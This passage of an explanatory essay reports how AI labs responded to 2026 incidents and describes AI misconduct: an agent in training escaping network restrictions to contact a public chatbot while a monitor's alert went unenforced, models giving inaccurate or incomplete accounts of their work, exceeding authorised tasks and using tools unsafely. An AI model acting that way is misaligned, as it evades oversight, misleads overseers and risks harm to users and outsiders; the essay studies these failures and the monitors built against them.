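Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also changed its guidance for testers, who should now tell a model not to use the internet instead of saying it has no access, because a model that believes it is offline may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise.

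OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company's statement that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also introduced tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the activity automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time.

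On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements began, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes but that the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Either the automatic pause didn't cover this run or it didn't work as Fortune had described. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and any use of tools for its most capable models, and resumed training only after cutting off their internet access.

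Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. She thought companies should take enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, whether by choice or under compulsion. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) expressed less confidence that companies would take enough time under market pressure, and reported that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left.

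### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a company will act before a fault reaches customers. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. In late September it said it wouldn't, because internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. In some tests, the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the task it was authorised to do without checking with the user, and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

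*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Wei Dai's argument about legible problems assumes this kind of delay. The delay also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let deception block a release, though the company was also under public scrutiny for its security incidents when it shelved the model.

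The faults came with an improvement that customers wanted. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", meaning stopping before it finishes a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions and still have it push through obstacles.

Customers may want an agent to ask permission less often than other people would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent meets 100 obstacles and is allowed to get round 95 of them. Each request for permission costs the user $2, and each of the five forbidden actions would cost the user $10 and outsiders $500. Asking every time would cost the user $200 and save the user only $50, although it would prevent $2,550 of harm in total. A company that considered only its customers' preferences would therefore sell an agent that rarely asks.

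On 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was in a close contest with Anthropic for business customers, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

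That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1, whose reports on its own work were also unreliable. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model, so OpenAI may have reduced the fault a good deal in between. But the released version was still worse on this point than the model customers already had. OpenAI used the delay to produce a model it was willing to sell, but the delay was too short, or not directed enough at this fault, to restore the earlier standard.

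Events in 2026 support the optimists' view that companies will go to great lengths to fix a fault once it is visible. Companies suspended expensive training, moved engineers off products and gave up a planned release. But most of these steps came only after a break-in, and OpenAI had another escape a month after it announced its first pause, which supports the pessimists' concern about timing. As far as anyone has reported, the victims so far have been able to repair the damage, which gave companies time to learn from their mistakes. Companies would not have that time if an agent did something irreversible, and the tests most likely to catch such an agent beforehand would have to look for behaviour that no earlier model had shown.
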